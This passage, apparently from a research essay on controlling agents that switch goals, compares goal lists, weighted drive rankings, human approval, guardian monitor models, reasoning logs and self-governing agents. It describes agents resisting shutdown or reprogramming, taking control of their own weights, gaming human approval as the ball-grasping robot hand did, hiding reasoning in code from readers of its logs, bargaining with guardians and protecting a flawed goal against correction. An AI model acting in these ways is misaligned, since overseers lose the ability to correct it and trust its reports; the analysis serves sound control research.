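A list of permitted goals is the simplest control, and it works well for agents that can't go beyond it, such as MAGELLAN, which can practise only the goals it receives. But a list doesn't restrict how an agent pursues those goals. An agent that makes flexible plans may adopt unlisted goals as steps, and Byrnes argues that some steps help with almost any long-term goal. His example is an agent that wants to cure cancer and therefore tries to avoid being shut down or reprogrammed. The listed goals can also be ambiguous. "Clear the corridor" might cover moving chairs to one side or locking people out of the building.

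Editing the ranking rule gives designers finer control. Byrnes describes a design in which an agent keeps a separate value estimate for each of its drives and a simple formula combines them. Suppose the robot rates a delivery at 8 for parcels and 1 for upkeep, and a workshop visit at 3 for parcels and 5 for upkeep. With equal weights, the delivery wins 9 to 8. If the designer doubles the weight on upkeep, the workshop wins 13 to 10, and the robot's plans change at once. A robot with a single value estimate would have to relearn it from new rewards. The designer can also see from the separate estimates which drive made a plan attractive, even if the plan is hard to understand.

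The numbers still have to measure the right thing. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made many tiny ones. A robot that ranked jobs by the number of parcels delivered might similarly leave all the heavy ones until last. Byrnes also acknowledges that a capable agent with long-term goals would have a reason to take control of the weights itself.

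Human approval of goal switches lets people use judgement that nobody has managed to put into a rule, but it takes time and introduces errors. Suppose a robot proposes 200 switches a day, of which 4 would be harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest will let through a harmful switch every two or three days and block about ten useful ones daily. At one minute per decision, reviewing them all takes over three hours a day. Reviewing only the important switches would save most of this time, but someone has to decide in advance which ones are important.

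A second program could do the reviewing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having an older, less capable model grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and blocking plans that fail. Herd suggests an independent check before an agent uses a tool or changes its stored goals. In Wang's experiment, an outside program decided which tasks a model should hand over. This gives some reason to expect outside enforcement to help, although those decisions concerned the model's ability, not its goals. Goertzel doubts that guardian systems will work for very capable agents, because the guardians would need good motives too, and an agent might bargain with them.

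An agent can also learn to seek approval itself. In one experiment, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. An agent that needed approval for each goal switch might learn to describe its switches in ways that win approval, or to avoid declaring them. The homeostatic robot has no explicit switches to declare, because its priorities are implicit in its actions.

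Records take less work to add than any other control, but their failures are the easiest to overlook. The surprise score of Xie's agent did not change even when the agent died, so a log of that score would have shown no sign of a problem. Records from a language model can also mislead, because a model that can detect that people read its reasoning may learn to produce acceptable explanations. Herd expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to work this out eventually, and thinks it might then hide its real reasoning in a code or in steps that it doesn't write down.

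An observer can test the robot's log by using it to predict the robot's behaviour. Suppose the observer can predict 70% of the robot's next goals from its past choices alone. If adding the log raises this to 90%, the log contains information about how the robot sets priorities. Even a detailed log adds nothing if the figure stays at 70%. The observer should repeat the test in unfamiliar situations, since a log that predicts routine choices well may fail there.

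Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful switches and an automatic check of the records misses 20%, the two together miss 2% when their errors are independent. But if both rely on the same written explanation, a convincing one can mislead both, and together they could miss as many as 10%.

### Agents that govern themselves

Several recent proposals would give the agent more of this work. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) argues that agents should assess their own abilities, decide what to learn and evaluate how well they have learned. The agent, rather than the designer, would then set part of the ranking rule. It could replace a rule that no longer suited it, but an observer who knew the original rule could no longer rely on it to predict what the agent would practise.

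Ji and colleagues propose metacognition as a framework for generative AI that governs itself within limits. Herd has suggested that agents might use metacognition to detect and reject unwanted goals that enter their reasoning. If so, the ability that could lead an agent to reinterpret its goals would also help it keep them. Which effect is stronger would depend on the standard the agent used to judge goals unwanted, which would come from training.

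These are arguments about how to build agents, and no experiment has yet shown that building agents this way keeps their goals stable or makes their goal switches predictable. Researchers have tested only narrower mechanisms. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' training, each question fixed the goal. MIDCA could change its goals, but only through operations that its designers had listed.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of agents the same starting goals, a long series of tasks, and memory that lasts between tasks. Only one group could revise its rule for ranking goals. Researchers could then compare how well each group served its original goals, how accurately an observer predicted its switches between goals, and whether it accepted a correction late in the series. They would also need to give some agents a flawed goal at the start, because an agent that governs itself well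 might protect a bad goal as effectively as a good one.
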